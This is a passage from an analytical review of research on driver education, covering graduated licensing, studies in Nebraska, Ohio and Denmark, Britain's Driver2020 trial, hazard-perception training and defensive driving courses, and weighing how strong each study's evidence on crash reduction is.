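In 1981 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety argued that schools should stop teaching driver education because it put more 16- and 17-year-olds on the road without reducing crashes (Education Week, 1981). That year NHTSA also removed driver education from its list of priority programmes. The final DeKalb results were not yet out, but an interim report, *Safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project*, had found no significant difference in crashes. Between 1976 and 1986 the share of New Jersey schools offering driver education fell from 96% to 40%. Lonero and Mayhew are unsure whether the experiment caused such cuts or gave schools an excuse to save money.

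Supporters can reply that earlier driving is a benefit. A teenager with a licence can take a job across town, and a parent no longer has to drive them there. On this view, crashes that result from the extra driving are a drawback of mobility and do not show that the teaching failed.

The DeKalb figures support this account of the teaching. By the end of the period Roberts and Kwan covered, 31.5% of licence holders in the training groups had crashed, compared with 31.7% in the control group. The courses raised the share of students with licences by 3.0 percentage points. If the additional drivers had crashed as often as the control group's licence holders, the share of all students who crashed would have risen by about 1.0 point. It rose by 0.8 points, which is close to what we would expect if the courses produced more drivers without changing how they drove.

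But governments funded the courses to prevent crashes, and anyone who makes this reply is no longer defending them on that ground. Someone who defends driver education as a way to help teenagers get about has to show that the mobility justifies the harm from crashes, including harm to passengers and other road users who gain nothing from the earlier licence.

The available evidence suggests that later licensing prevents some crashes rather than just delaying them. Williams, Karpf and Zador (1983), in *Variations in minimum licensing age and fatal motor vehicle crashes*, compared New Jersey, where licensing began at 17, with Massachusetts, where it began at 16½, and Connecticut, where it began at 16. They estimated that raising the age from 16 to 17 would cut 16-year-old drivers' involvement in fatal crashes by 65 to 85%, without raising fatal crash rates at older ages. Robertson and Zador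 likewise found that delayed licensing made no significant difference to fatal crash rates among licensed drivers aged 18 and 19.

Schools can avoid the extra crashes without abolishing their courses. Roberts and Kwan recommend that future courses discourage early licensing, and that schools offer them only as part of randomised trials. A state can also keep the lessons but stop letting graduates get a licence sooner, or use graduated licensing to delay unsupervised driving whether or not a teenager has taken a course.

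## Driver education since graduated licensing

Graduated licensing lets new drivers take on riskier driving in stages. In Nebraska, for example, a teenager can get a learner's permit at 15, a provisional permit at 16 and a full licence at 17 at the earliest. Provisional permit holders can drive alone, but mostly not between midnight and 6 a.m. For the first six months, they can carry at most one young passenger from outside the family. Such systems spread through North America in the 1990s and 2000s, partly because driver education had produced disappointing results.

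According to Simons-Morton and Ehsani, the learner stage in North America used to last a few weeks and now generally lasts six months or more. If everyone has to wait that long, a course can hasten licensing only among teenagers who would otherwise have waited even longer. Early licensing should therefore cause fewer extra crashes than it did in the DeKalb experiment.

The question now is whether lessons add anything to the waiting period and supervised practice. American states differ on whether to require them. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in Young Driver Training Requirements by State*, found that 28 states in 2022 required drivers under 18 to have both lessons with an instructor and supervised practice. Another 17 required no lessons, and six of those required no practice either.

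### Courses that shorten the wait

Some places let course graduates move through the stages faster, which brings back the old problem of earlier licensing. Nova Scotia did this when it introduced graduated licensing in October 1994. Learners had to wait six months before driving alone, but only three if they took a course.

Mayhew, Simpson and colleagues, in *Specific and long-term effects of Nova Scotia's Graduated Licensing Program*, compared people who got their learner's permits in the two years before the program began with those who got them in the two years after. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, the program halved the crash rate in the first six months after the permit. It lowered the rate by about 10% in the first two years of licensed driving, when they could not drive alone between midnight and 5 a.m. Once they had full licences, they crashed as often as the earlier group had. Most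 of the benefit therefore came from keeping beginners supervised for longer, and there is little sign that they became better drivers.

Course graduates had crash rates no lower than those of teenagers who had started before graduated licensing existed, and Mayhew and colleagues concluded that the three-month discount had no safety benefit. Teenagers in a hurry to drive may have been the most likely to choose the course. But the discount alone could easily have this effect, because supervised driving is much safer than driving alone. *Crash Profile of New Zealand Novice Drivers* (2007), which matched licence and crash records from 1999 to 2006, also found the learner stage relatively safe.

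Suppose that 1,000 learners have one crash a month between them while supervised, 13 a month in their first two months of driving alone, and 10 a month after that. In the first year after getting their permits, they would have 6 + 26 + 40 = 72 crashes if they waited six months to drive alone, and 3 + 26 + 70 = 99 if they waited three. To make up for the three-month discount, the course would have to prevent 28% of the crashes its graduates have when driving alone, and no randomised trial of a basic course has shown an effect that large.

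Elsewhere, it is harder to say which part of graduated licensing prevents crashes. Simons-Morton and Ehsani list later licensing, more practice, and limits on when and with whom people drive. They found no convincing evidence that the amount of supervised practice matters, although the requirement is typically 50 hours in the United States and 120 in the Australian state of Victoria. TRL's *Graduated driver licensing in the Isle of Man* adds that drivers are older and more mature by the time the restrictions end.

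### Nebraska: a course or 50 logged hours

Nebraska gives course graduates no such discount, which makes it a good place to study driver education. To get a provisional permit, a teenager either takes a course or submits a log of 50 hours of driving with an adult, at least 10 of them after dark. The course normally includes at least 20 hours in the classroom and five behind the wheel. The other rules are the same for both groups.

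Shell, Newman and colleagues (2015), in *Driver education and teen crashes and traffic violations*, followed 151,880 teenagers, almost all of those who got a provisional permit from 2003 to 2010. Just over half had taken a course. The table shows the share of each group with each outcome in their first year. The last column gives the odds for the practice group divided by the odds for the course group, adjusted for sex, ethnicity, local household income, urban or rural home and age at getting the permit.

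| First-year outcome | Course | Logged practice | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 11.1% | 12.9% | 1.22 |
| Crash with injury or death | 2.1% | 2.6% | 1.24 |
| Traffic violation | 10.4% | 18.3% | 1.74 |
| Drink-driving violation | 0.06% | 0.16% | 1.63 |

In the second year, 8.4% of the course group and 9.5% of the practice group crashed. With so many drivers, chance cannot explain these differences.

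Selection on the characteristics that Shell and colleagues could measure does not explain why course graduates crashed less. Graduates were more often girls, white and urban, and they came from richer areas. Adjusting for these differences slightly widened the gap in crashes, from an odds ratio of about 1.19 to 1.22, probably because urban teenagers crashed more and were also more likely to take a course.

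They had no information about personality, school grades or how strict the parents were. An earlier manuscript of the study, Shell, Newman and colleagues' *Driver education and teen crashes and traffic violations*, shows how much one missing variable can matter. It did not adjust for age at getting the permit, and its odds ratio for drink-driving violations was 2.45. Adjusting for age reduced this to 1.63, although the two groups differed in average age by only about two months. The ratio for crashes hardly changed, so age does not explain the gap in crashes, but some other, unmeasured difference could.

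Such a difference would have to be large to explain the whole gap. For example, if teenagers who are twice as likely to crash as the rest made up 20% of the course group, they would have to make up about 40% of the practice group. This is possible, since 76% more of the practice group had a traffic violation. Five hours of driving and 20 in a classroom may have taught people to obey the law, but they seem unlikely to have produced such a large difference in violations. Some of the difference may also come from the records, which leave out tickets cleared through diversion programmes, because richer families may have used these programmes more.

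The study also didn't measure distance driven. Under the square-root rule from the section on exposure, lower mileage alone would explain the course graduates' 14% fewer crashes only if they had driven about 26% less. In DeKalb, trained students drove about 15% less than the control group. A similar difference in Nebraska would explain a little over half of the gap in crashes.

Even with equal waiting times, course graduates got their permits earlier, at an average age of 16.15 compared with 16.33. That gave them about 11% more months of driving alone before they turned 18. If the course caused this difference, the extra driving would cancel much of the course's benefit per teenager. But keen families may have been more likely both to choose a course and to apply early.

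Shell and colleagues accept that they cannot draw strong causal conclusions, but they still call driver education "meaningfully effective". Their data are convincing evidence that course graduates had fewer crashes per driver, but much weaker evidence that the course was the reason. The study also compared the course with another way of preparing, logging 50 hours of driving, and nobody checked how many of those hours the teenagers had driven.

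Shell and colleagues cite other favourable studies from places with graduated licensing. Course graduates in Oregon, who need only 50 hours of supervised practice instead of 100, had fewer crashes and traffic citations. A comparison of 46 states and 11 Canadian jurisdictions linked compulsory driver education in the learner stage to a 34.5% lower risk of death among 18-year-olds, but no reduction among those aged 16 or 19. It is hard to see why a course would protect drivers only at 18, so this result may well be due to chance.

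### Ohio: licences before and after 18

For many years, people in Ohio who wanted a licence before they turned 18 had to take 24 hours of classes and eight hours of lessons on the road, practise for 50 hours and hold a learner's permit for six months. Anyone who waited until 18 was exempt from these requirements.

Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, studied 136,643 people under 25 who first took the state's driving exam in 2018. They linked the licence records to police crash reports over the following year.

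| Age | Training required | Failed first exam | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 2 months | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | 21.6% | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | Yes | 30.9% | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | No | 37.5% | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | No | 44.2% | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | No | 43.5% | 27.2 | 130.5 |

In Ohio, people who got their licences at 16 crashed less than those who got them at 18, although they would normally be expected to crash more because both youth and inexperience raise crash risk. After Walshe and colleagues adjusted for neighbourhood income and education, time with a permit, failed exams and the final exam score, the 16-year-olds had 27% fewer crashes in the first two months and 19% fewer over the year.

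The crash rate among 17-year-olds is a reason to doubt that the lessons caused this. They had to take the same training as 16-year-olds, yet they crashed more. With only neighbourhood income and education taken into account, 16-year-olds had about 15% fewer crashes over the year than 17-year-olds, who had 9% fewer than 18-year-olds. Training can't explain the larger difference, between 16- and 17-year-olds, because both groups had to take the same lessons. Teenagers who get licences as soon as they can may have more careful parents, better cars or more chances to practise, which could also explain why 18-year-olds did worse than 17-year-olds.

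The oldest group, people who got their licences between 21 and 24, did not have to take training and failed the exam twice as often as 16-year-olds, but had almost the same crash rate. Maturity probably helped them. The result also shows that the skills tested in this exam, such as steering around markers and handling turns, do little to predict which age groups will crash more.

The gap between 16- and 18-year-olds was widest in the first two months and had largely closed by the second half of the year. This favours the training as an explanation, because good preparation should matter most at the start, while a difference in character should last longer. But the younger drivers had also completed 50 hours of practice and held a permit for six months, and the study cannot separate the effects of these from those of the lessons.

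Walshe and colleagues also did not know how far anyone drove. Only drivers under 18 faced restrictions, so they may have driven less at night or with friends. Someone who waits until 18 may get a licence because of a new job and start driving long distances at once. Almost nobody aged 18 or over had taken the training, so the researchers could not make the most useful comparison, between trained and untrained drivers of the same age.

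### Compulsory courses for adults under 21

A later change in Ohio law allows a better test of driver education. Since 30 September 2025, new drivers aged 18 to 20 have needed the same classes and lessons (Henry, *New law requires driver's education for Ohioans under 21*). If lessons prevent crashes, the crash rate of people licensed at 18 to 20 should fall relative to that of people licensed at 21 to 24, whose rules did not change. Researchers would need to watch for people who rushed to get a licence before the deadline or who now wait until 21.

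The state's governor, Mike DeWine, defended the law by saying that training makes young people safer drivers. Ingles (2025) also reports that 58% of the fatal crashes caused by teenage drivers in the previous year involved 18- and 19-year-olds. Many of these drivers had probably taken a course, since 64% of new drivers under 25 in Walshe and colleagues' data had applied for a licence at 16 or 17, when training was compulsory. The 58% figure therefore does not show that a lack of training was to blame.

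A year after Ohio's new licensing rules, the state announced that an additional 25,000 people had completed driver training, an increase of nearly 30%, according to *Ohio Driver Training Expands Sharply One Year After New Licensing Rules* (2026). The number of instructors had grown by nearly half. The law is reaching people, but only crash records can show whether it reduces crashes.

Other states are following. From 1 January 2027, Virginia will require new drivers aged 18 to 20 to take a course and hold a learner's permit for at least 90 days. Until now they could choose between a course and 60 days with a permit, as people aged 21 and over still can (All Virginia News, *First-time Virginia drivers ages 18 to 20 will need driver's ed*, 2026). From the same date, Colorado will require applicants aged 15 to 17 to take a 30-hour course before getting a permit, while older applicants under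 21 can take a four-hour course instead (Pagosa Daily Post, *New Driving Laws for 2027 Will Target Teen Safety*, 2026). Washington State is also extending driver education to older applicants (KIRO 7, *Getting a WA driver's license is about to get a lot harder*, 2026).

*Virginia to require driver's education for first-time drivers ages 18 to 20* (Cline, 2026) describes a debate over what to do about inexperience. Karrie Delaney, who sponsored the bill, argued that new drivers have their most serious crashes early on, whatever their age. The Nova Scotia records discussed earlier support this, since crash rates fell quickly even among people who started at 20 or older. But they do not show that a course can replace experience. Some opponents preferred more supervised driving, for which the evidence is no better. Another opponent, David Suetterlein, objected to the cost and to creating a barrier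 for young people looking for work.

Cost could also affect the crash figures. If some 18-year-olds cannot pay for a course and put off driving, crashes per young adult will fall even if the lessons teach nothing, as happened with Louisiana's 15-year-olds. Walshe and colleagues warned in their Ohio study that compulsory lessons at 18 or later could stop people in poorer areas from driving, and suggested reducing fees for those in need.

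Georgia has required courses for longer. Under a 2005 law, 16-year-olds must take 30 hours of classes and six hours of driving with an instructor, and in 2021 the state extended the rule to 17-year-olds. Students can take the classes online at their own pace, and can replace the instructor's lessons with a workbook of exercises to do with a parent. The Georgia State Auditor concluded in *Driver Education* (2024) that the effect of driver education on safety was unclear. The audit cites a 2021 study in which teenagers who had classes in person and lessons with an instructor did better than those who used the online course and the workbook.

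Albert (2025) wrote in *Does Driver's Ed Really Make Roads Safer?* that the auditors found the programme "wasn't actually producing safer drivers". This overstates their finding, which was that the evidence was mixed, and the two state agencies responsible for the programme disputed even that. The 2021 comparison has the same weakness as the Nebraska one, because families chose the method. Lessons cost money, and the state paid for fewer than 5,000 of the more than 85,000 students who completed a course in the 2023 fiscal year.

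### The trial in Pennsylvania

Only random assignment can deal with this problem properly, and the Pennsylvania trial mentioned in the first section uses it. Pennsylvania does not require lessons, so Walshe and colleagues can withhold them from some learners without breaking any rule. The trial, called DRIVER, began enrolling 16- and 17-year-olds with learner's permits in August 2024. All of them must complete the state's 65 hours of supervised practice. A computer assigns them to one of three groups of about 333:

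- Professional lessons: six hours on the road with an instructor, in four sessions.
- Hazard training: about two hours online, practising how to anticipate hazards and keep attention on the road.
- Control: about two hours online on vehicle maintenance, seat belts and child seats, with nothing about driving skill.

The researchers expect the hazard training to lower crash risk more than the lessons, because it deals with the errors behind most new drivers' crashes. They expect the lessons to prepare drivers better for the state's driving exam. They plan an intention-to-treat analysis and a separate estimate for those who complete at least two-thirds of their training.

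Walshe and colleagues wrongly write that DeKalb was the only earlier study to assign behind-the-wheel training at random. The reference they give for this is a report on the New Zealand trial, which Roberts and Kwan's review includes along with the Australian one. They also call their study the first randomised trial of driver training in four decades, but Farmer and Wells published the Maryland skid trial in 2015. Their study does seem to be the first large trial of ordinary lessons since graduated licensing became common.

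The trial is too small to measure an effect on crashes. At the rate for 16-year-olds in Ohio, each group would have about nine police-reported crashes in its first two months of driving alone, so the trial could easily miss even a halving. Its main measure of safety is how many times a driver brakes hard per 100 miles during those two months, which a phone app records. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in hard braking. Drivers will also report their own crashes.

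Some evidence links hard braking to crash risk. Simons-Morton and Ehsani describe a study that put recording equipment in the cars of 42 new drivers for 18 months. Drivers who more often braked hard, cornered sharply or made other harsh manoeuvres had more crashes and near-crashes (correlation 0.60). That is much stronger than the correlations for questionnaires, but it comes from few drivers and combines crashes with near-crashes, which are far more common. Part of the correlation may also come from how near-crashes are defined, since the definition often involves hard braking.

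Even a strong correlation across drivers between hard braking and crashes would not prove that training which reduces hard braking also reduces crashes. Someone who follows too closely or notices hazards late often has to brake hard, and better anticipation should make this rarer. But a driver who never notices a hazard does not brake at all. If training helps that driver see a cyclist at the last moment, the app records an extra hard stop where there might have been a collision. Hard-braking counts also exclude crashes in which a driver takes a bend too fast and leaves the road without braking. Hard braking is probably also more frequent per mile in city traffic, however well someone drives.

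The measure also counts events per mile, so it cannot show whether a course leads people to drive more or get their licences sooner. The app records distance, and the researchers will know when each learner gets a licence, so they could report both.

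## Training aimed at motives, self-knowledge and hazards

Most of the courses described so far taught car control, traffic rules or both. Some researchers think these courses do little for safety because they ignore why people drive as they do. A teenager who drives to impress friends may use any new skill to show off. On this view, training has to address drivers' motives and self-knowledge as well as their skill.

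### The Goals for Driver Education matrix

The best-known version of this idea is the Goals for Driver Education matrix, which Hatakka, Keskinen, Gregersen and Glad developed in a European research project in 1999. Gregersen and Glad had both seen skill training have unwanted effects, Gregersen in the Stockholm skid experiment and Glad in the evaluation of Norway's ice courses.

*Driver Competence in a Hierarchical Perspective; Implications for Driver Education* (Peräaho, Keskinen and Hatakka, 2003) explains the matrix in detail. The rows are four levels of driving, and the columns are three kinds of things to learn at each level. The table gives a shortened version.

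| Level | Knowledge and skills | Risk-increasing factors | Self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals for life and skills for living | How values, lifestyle and friends affect driving | Social pressure, drinking or drug use | One's own motives and control of impulses |
| Goals and context of driving | Planning a trip and deciding whether it is necessary | Driving tired, drunk or with friends who urge speed | One's own usual reasons for driving |
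| Mastery of traffic situations | Rules, speed, safety margins, signalling | Short gaps, bad weather, pedestrians and cyclists | One's own driving style and hazard perception |
| Vehicle manoeuvring | Steering, braking, how tyres grip | Ice, worn tyres | One's own strengths and weaknesses in car control |

Suppose an 18-year-old plans to drive three friends home from a party at 2 a.m. At the level of goals and context, the driver needs to know things like how to plan the evening so that somebody is fit to drive or nobody has to. The risks are tiredness, alcohol and passengers who want to go faster. Self-evaluation might mean admitting, "I show off when my friends are in the car." Traditional lessons mostly cover the first column of the two lowest levels.

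Peräaho and colleagues claim that the higher levels govern how drivers use their lower-level skills. They describe a young man whose identity depends on cars. He looks for chances to show off, so he drives at night with friends, as fast as he can. At that speed he has more to notice and less time to notice it, and the car is harder to control. A nervous beginner with no wish to impress anyone drives slowly or stays at home, and is fairly safe despite handling the car badly. The lower levels also influence the higher ones, because drivers learn from the results of what they do.

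The claim is plausible and has some evidence behind it. Helman and colleagues cite a survey of 7,075 drivers on a speed-awareness course, in which those with the worst sleep habits were nearly three times as likely to have been in a collision as those with the best. The link remained after the analysis allowed for age and choice of speed, so people's lives outside the car seem to affect their crash risk.

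But Peräaho and colleagues go too far when they argue that no amount of skill can make up for unsafe motives. New drivers' crash rates fall steeply within months, even though they report breaking more rules over time. Their goals in life probably haven't improved that quickly, so they must be learning something at the lower levels that protects them.

The claim is also hard to test, because one can attribute a skill course's failure to its students' unsafe motives and its success to safe ones. A fair test would measure motives before the course and use them to predict who will benefit. The Lillehammer project in Norway came closest. It adapted its track course to whether learners liked speed, and it found no clear reduction in crashes.

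Peräaho and colleagues accept that people form their goals and values before they start driving lessons, and that ordinary teaching does not easily change them. They compare the problem to persuading committed smokers that smoking is harmful. If they are right, a driving course is least able to change goals and values, the level that matters most for safety.

One proposal is to have learners apply what they are taught to themselves. Its supporters cite an experiment on contraception in which one group of students heard about the risk of venereal disease and another about its long-term effects. A third group imagined how they would feel the morning after unprotected sex with a casual partner. Only the third group later changed their behaviour. This experiment does not show that reflection prevents crashes, and a 2010 review by Helman and colleagues found no real success in attempts to change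 driving style through attitudes.

### The Danish reform of 1986

The Danish reform predated the matrix but moved lessons in the same direction. From 1 October 1986, instructors had to follow a detailed curriculum that centred on teaching about risk, progressed from easy to hard exercises and coordinated theory with practice.

Carstensen (1999), in *Effekten af ændringen i den danske køreuddannelse i 1986*, sent four questionnaires over five and a half years to about 7,000 people who had learned to drive either before or after Denmark changed its driver training in 1986. In the first 18 months after the driving test, the later group had significantly fewer crashes per kilometre. The earlier group had driven through harsher winters, but the later group's rate was still about 15% lower when slippery-road crashes were left out. After the first 18 months, the two groups' crash rates did not differ.

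Carstensen checked several other explanations. Experienced drivers' collisions with other road users did not fall significantly over the same years, so a general improvement in road safety is unlikely to be the reason. The fall in collisions with others occurred entirely among people who said they had not driven drunk, so the decline in drink-driving is also unlikely to explain it. A change in mileage is unlikely too, because under the square-root rule from the section on exposure, the later group would have had to drive about 38% further for that alone to lower their rate per kilometre by 15%.

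The best evidence that the lessons mattered comes from what people said they had been taught. Carstensen picked out four features of good teaching under the new rules, which were an instructor who followed a plan, motorway driving, driving in the dark, and a first road lesson that was not mostly in a town centre. In the earlier group, 20% had received all four, compared with 52% of the later group. People who had received all four had fewer collisions with other road users, and once Carstensen allowed for this, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

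The four features may not explain the whole improvement. To produce a 15% fall alone, they would have to cut crashes by about 43% among the people who received them, much more than any randomised trial of a basic course has found. Careful learners may also have chosen careful instructors. Helman and colleagues add that Carstensen did not control for changes in who was learning to drive, which could have occurred if the new course made a licence more expensive.

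Denmark's result is some of the more encouraging evidence for compulsory lessons, but it gives little support to aiming lessons at motives. The later group reported driving more slowly and being less keen to compete in traffic, but their single-vehicle crashes, which often involve speed and showing off, did not fall. They had fewer collisions with other road users and fewer crashes in low-speed manoeuvres such as parking. This pattern suggests that learners became better at dealing with traffic, the matrix's second-lowest level.

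Austria went further in 2003 by requiring new drivers to return in the year after their test for two drives with an instructor and a day that combines track exercises with a group discussion led by a psychologist. Injury crashes among young drivers fell afterwards. However, the rules changed for all new drivers at once, so this evidence has the same weakness as the Danish study. It also cannot separate the effect of the discussion from that of the track exercises or the extra drives.

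### Group discussion at a Swedish company

The strongest result in favour of working on drivers' judgement comes from adults who drove for their jobs. *Road safety improvement in large companies* (Gregersen, Brehmer and Morén, 1996) compared four ways of reducing crashes at the Swedish telephone company Televerket, using five groups of about 900 drivers each. One group took driver training, one held group discussions, one was the target of a safety campaign, one could earn bonuses for driving without a crash, and the fifth was a control group. The researchers measured how many crashes the drivers caused per unit of distance driven.

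*Company car drivers* (Gregersen, 1999) reports that the crash rate fell by 55.8% in the discussion group, 39.7% in the training group and 23.5% in the bonus group. The changes in the campaign and control groups were not significant. Discussion was also the most cost-effective of the four measures.

At another company, 172 electricians held such discussions in three meetings with their usual work teams. At the first meeting they listed 183 problems they had in traffic, at the second they came up with 594 possible solutions, and at the third they made 53 commitments to change how they drove. Drivers may find a promise made in front of colleagues harder to ignore than an instructor's advice.

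In a presentation that lists the Televerket experiment among the properly controlled studies of driving at work, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) describes the training as "insight" training. Both of the more successful measures therefore tried to change how drivers saw risk. Because the training was not a course in car control, its result does not contradict the poor record of skid-recovery courses.

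The experiment has several weaknesses. The researchers matched whole sections of the company on things such as past crash rates instead of randomly assigning each driver. Drivers in one section share managers, routes and vehicles, so a change in any of these could affect many of them at once. If 900 drivers come from only a handful of sections, they provide less information than 900 independent drivers would.

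The ranking of the measures is also less certain than the percentages suggest. For example, if each group had 100 crashes beforehand, the difference between discussion and training could easily be due to chance. The evidence for bonuses is weaker still, because in an earlier analysis only discussion and training did significantly better than the control group. A bonus for crash-free driving also gives drivers a reason not to report minor crashes.

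Even so, a fall of more than half is hard to dismiss, and the study is worth repeating with more sections assigned at random. ETSC warns that most published studies of safety at work describe a single company that tried several measures at once, and that many unpublished ones found no improvement. It is also unclear whether discussion would work for teenagers, who have no employer to organise the meetings and no work team to answer to.

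### Teaching drivers to notice hazards

Hazard training teaches a skill that should have the opposite effect on speed from skill in car control. Someone who learns to notice more hazards should find a given speed more worrying and slow down, so compensation would add to the benefit of the training.

McKenna, Horswill and Alexander (2006) tested this in *Does Anticipation Training Affect Drivers' Risk Taking?* Drivers who had practised anticipating hazards in films then took less risk in other filmed situations than drivers who had not, for example by choosing lower speeds. This supports the argument, but people may choose differently when they are actually driving, for example when they are late for work.

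A larger American study tested whether the Risk Awareness and Perception Training programme (RAPT) reduces crashes. RAPT uses pictures of the road to teach drivers where a hazard might be hidden, such as behind a truck parked next to a pedestrian crossing. Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016) recruited 5,251 Californians aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their road test, and compared the crashes of those who did the training with the crashes of those who only took a test of hazard anticipation.

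Over the following year, the training had no significant effect on crashes overall. Trained men had about 24% fewer crashes than untrained men, while trained women had about 11% more than untrained women, a non-significant increase. The difference between the sexes was significant, so it deserves a follow-up. But nobody has a good explanation for why pictures of hidden hazards should help only men, and an effect found in only half of a sample is more likely to be due to chance than one found in the whole sample.

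Noticing a hazard also requires looking at the road. Simons-Morton and Ehsani point out that beginners need most of their attention to manage the car. Once driving gets easier, it gets boring, and their attention drifts to more interesting things such as a phone.

In *Trial of Training to Reduce Driver Inattention in Teens with ADHD*, Epstein and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 152 teenagers with ADHD to conventional driver training or to a programme that taught them not to look away from the road for two seconds or more. In a simulator a month later, the teenagers taught to avoid long glances averaged 16.5 of them per drive, compared with 28.0 in the conventional group. The difference was almost as large after six months.

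Recorders in the teenagers' own cars then captured sudden changes in the car's motion for a year. In the attention group, 3.4% of these events were crashes or near-crashes, compared with 5.6% in the other group, a reduction of 40% (95% confidence interval 11% to 59%). Random assignment and recordings from real driving make this some of the best evidence that training can improve safety. However, the trial measured the share of events that were crashes or near-crashes, and most events were harmless. If the training made teenagers brake hard more often, for example, that share could fall without any fall in crashes per mile. The trial also trained attention in teenagers whose main problem was attention, so other teenagers may have less to gain.

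### Driver2020 in Britain

The Driver2020 trial tested whether such training would help if a government offered it to new drivers. The trial grew out of the British government's 2015 promise of £2 million for research on young drivers, made when it was looking for alternatives to the legal restrictions of graduated licensing. It recruited over 28,000 people aged 17 to 24, and the Department for Transport published its *Driver 2020 evaluation* in November 2025. The summary report, *Driver2020* (Helman and Weekley, 2024), describes five measures.

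Learners could get one of three:

- A logbook app that encouraged 100 hours of varied practice.
- Three online modules of hazard training, each about 35 minutes long.
- A six-hour class, later moved online, in which they discussed their goals, their limits and when to avoid driving.

People who had just passed their test could get one of two:

- An online agreement with a parent or other mentor to limit night driving and passengers.
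- A phone app that scored their driving and gave small rewards.

A computer assigned each person to one of these measures or to a control group, and people could ignore the measure they were offered. The researchers kept incentives small to imitate a real voluntary scheme. Few people took part, even though opening the logbook for one session or finishing one online module counted as taking part.

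| Measure | Took up the offer | Collisions per 1,000 miles | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logbook | 3% | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Hazard training | 11% | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Class | 5% | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| Mentoring agreement | 4% | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Driving app | 16% | 0.041 | 0.039 |

The rates cover the first year after the test and include everyone in each group who reported their collisions, whether or not they used what they were offered. None of the measures made a significant difference.

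So few learners did the hazard training that the trial had almost no chance of finding an effect on crashes. Weekley, Helman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Driver2020*, a detailed report on the learners, that they wanted 2,036 people per group, enough to detect a fall from 15% of drivers crashing to 12%, which is a reduction of a fifth across the whole group. If only 11% of a group does some hazard training, even a course that prevented all of those people's crashes would fall short of that reduction. The pandemic also closed test centres, so fewer than half the planned number of learners passed in time and completed the surveys.

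The 11% figure is slightly misleading for collisions, though, because it is a share of everyone recruited, and people who did the training were much more likely to fill in the surveys. Among the 769 people in the hazard group who completed every survey, 218 (about 28%) had done at least one module. The statistical model implies that this group had about 6% fewer collisions than the control group, with an interval from roughly 26% fewer to 19% more. Dividing the effect by the share who took part, as Farmer and Wells did in Maryland, gives about 21% fewer collisions among those who did a module. But the interval then runs from about 66% fewer to 85% more, so we cannot tell from the trial whether the hazard training works.

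Missing surveys are another problem. Weekley and colleagues call their main comparison an intention-to-treat analysis, but it leaves out the large majority of the learners they recruited. About 23% of the control group completed all the surveys, compared with 20% of the hazard group and 18% of those offered the class. Helman and Weekley write that random assignment should prevent self-selection from affecting the differences between groups. That holds for the groups as recruited, but if the offer of a course influenced who replied, the remaining groups may not have been alike.

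### What those who took part reported

There were too few users to analyse their collisions separately, so the researchers compared users' answers to other questions with those of similar people in the control group. In their first three months of driving, people who had done hazard training reported breaking the speed limit less often, averaging 11.4 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (all the time), compared with 14.3 for the control group. (One executive summary swaps these two figures.) The gap shrank to about one point in the next three months and had disappeared by the second half of the year.

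One would expect this result if noticing more hazards made people slow down, but it is weak evidence. It was barely significant and was one of many comparisons. People who had done two or three modules should have benefited most, but they showed no significant effect. Users and non-users also had similar numbers of near misses. The people who chose to do the training lived in richer areas than those who declined it. The researchers matched for this, but could not match for every way in which a volunteer might be more careful.

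Hazard-training users also needed fewer attempts to pass the theory test, 1.19 on average compared with 1.37. That test includes a hazard perception section, so the training may have helped, or its users may have been more diligent. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the tests, could not supply the users' hazard perception scores, so nobody knows whether the training improved their hazard perception.

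The other results show how difficult it is to measure self-knowledge. Users of the driving app rated their own driving as slightly more careless and risky than the control group rated theirs. The app may have made them worse drivers, or its feedback may have given them a more accurate picture of how they had always driven, which is what the self-evaluation column of the matrix calls for. Self-ratings cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

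Mentoring agreements produced the clearest change in behaviour. In months four to six, 15% of drivers who used them said they had limits on night driving, compared with 5% of the control group, and they did 26% of their driving in the dark, compared with 30%. Some drivers will therefore restrict themselves if somebody helps them plan it, but most of those who used an agreement still reported no such limits.

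### The content or the offer

Driver2020 gives good evidence that free, optional courses with small rewards will not noticeably reduce crashes among young British drivers, because hardly any of them will take part. It gives little evidence of what the courses would do for people who completed them. Only 82 of the people who took the class, which was the closest of the five to the ideas in the matrix, provided any survey data on their driving.

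Interviews with 134 participants help to explain the low participation. Learners mostly wanted to pass their test as soon as possible and were interested in whatever would help. Some had not understood what the offer was for, or had forgotten about it. People who had already passed were more concerned about safety. A further problem with voluntary training in motives is that young men who enjoy showing off have little reason to sign up for it.

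Making training compulsory, or randomly assigning learners to scheduled training, can get round this problem. The Pennsylvania trial, which assigns some learners to hazard training, should test the content better if most of them complete the training. Governments can also add a skill to the licence test, as Britain did with hazard perception in 2002, which gives learners a reason to practise it. Motives are much harder to test, because learners can work out which answers the examiner wants.

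## Advanced courses for licensed drivers and motorcycle riders

Some licensed drivers and riders take courses to improve their skills. Others go because an employer pays, a court sent them, or attending clears a ticket or lowers an insurance premium. They can already drive alone, so a course usually cannot put them on the road sooner, the way driver education did in DeKalb County. Any safety benefit from training should therefore be easier to see among licensed drivers than among learners.

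### Defensive driving and the gap between tickets and crashes

The National Safety Council, an American safety organisation, developed its Defensive Driving Course in the 1960s. According to Farmer and Wells, it is an eight-hour classroom course on subjects such as recognising hazards, keeping a proper following distance and avoiding a head-on collision.

Lund and Williams (1985), in *A review of the literature evaluating the Defensive Driving Course*, found 14 controlled studies and judged about a third of them strong. Only the weaker studies showed large benefits. In the strong ones, the course had no consistent effect on crashes, but graduates had about 10% fewer traffic violations.

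A weak study can easily find a large benefit if people take a course because they recently crashed. Suppose 90% of drivers have a 5% chance of crashing in any year and the other 10% have a 20% chance. Of the drivers who crash this year, fewer than 10% will crash again next year, even without training. If they all took a course between the two years, it would seem to have prevented about nine in ten crashes. Detecting this error requires a comparison with similar drivers who did not take the course.

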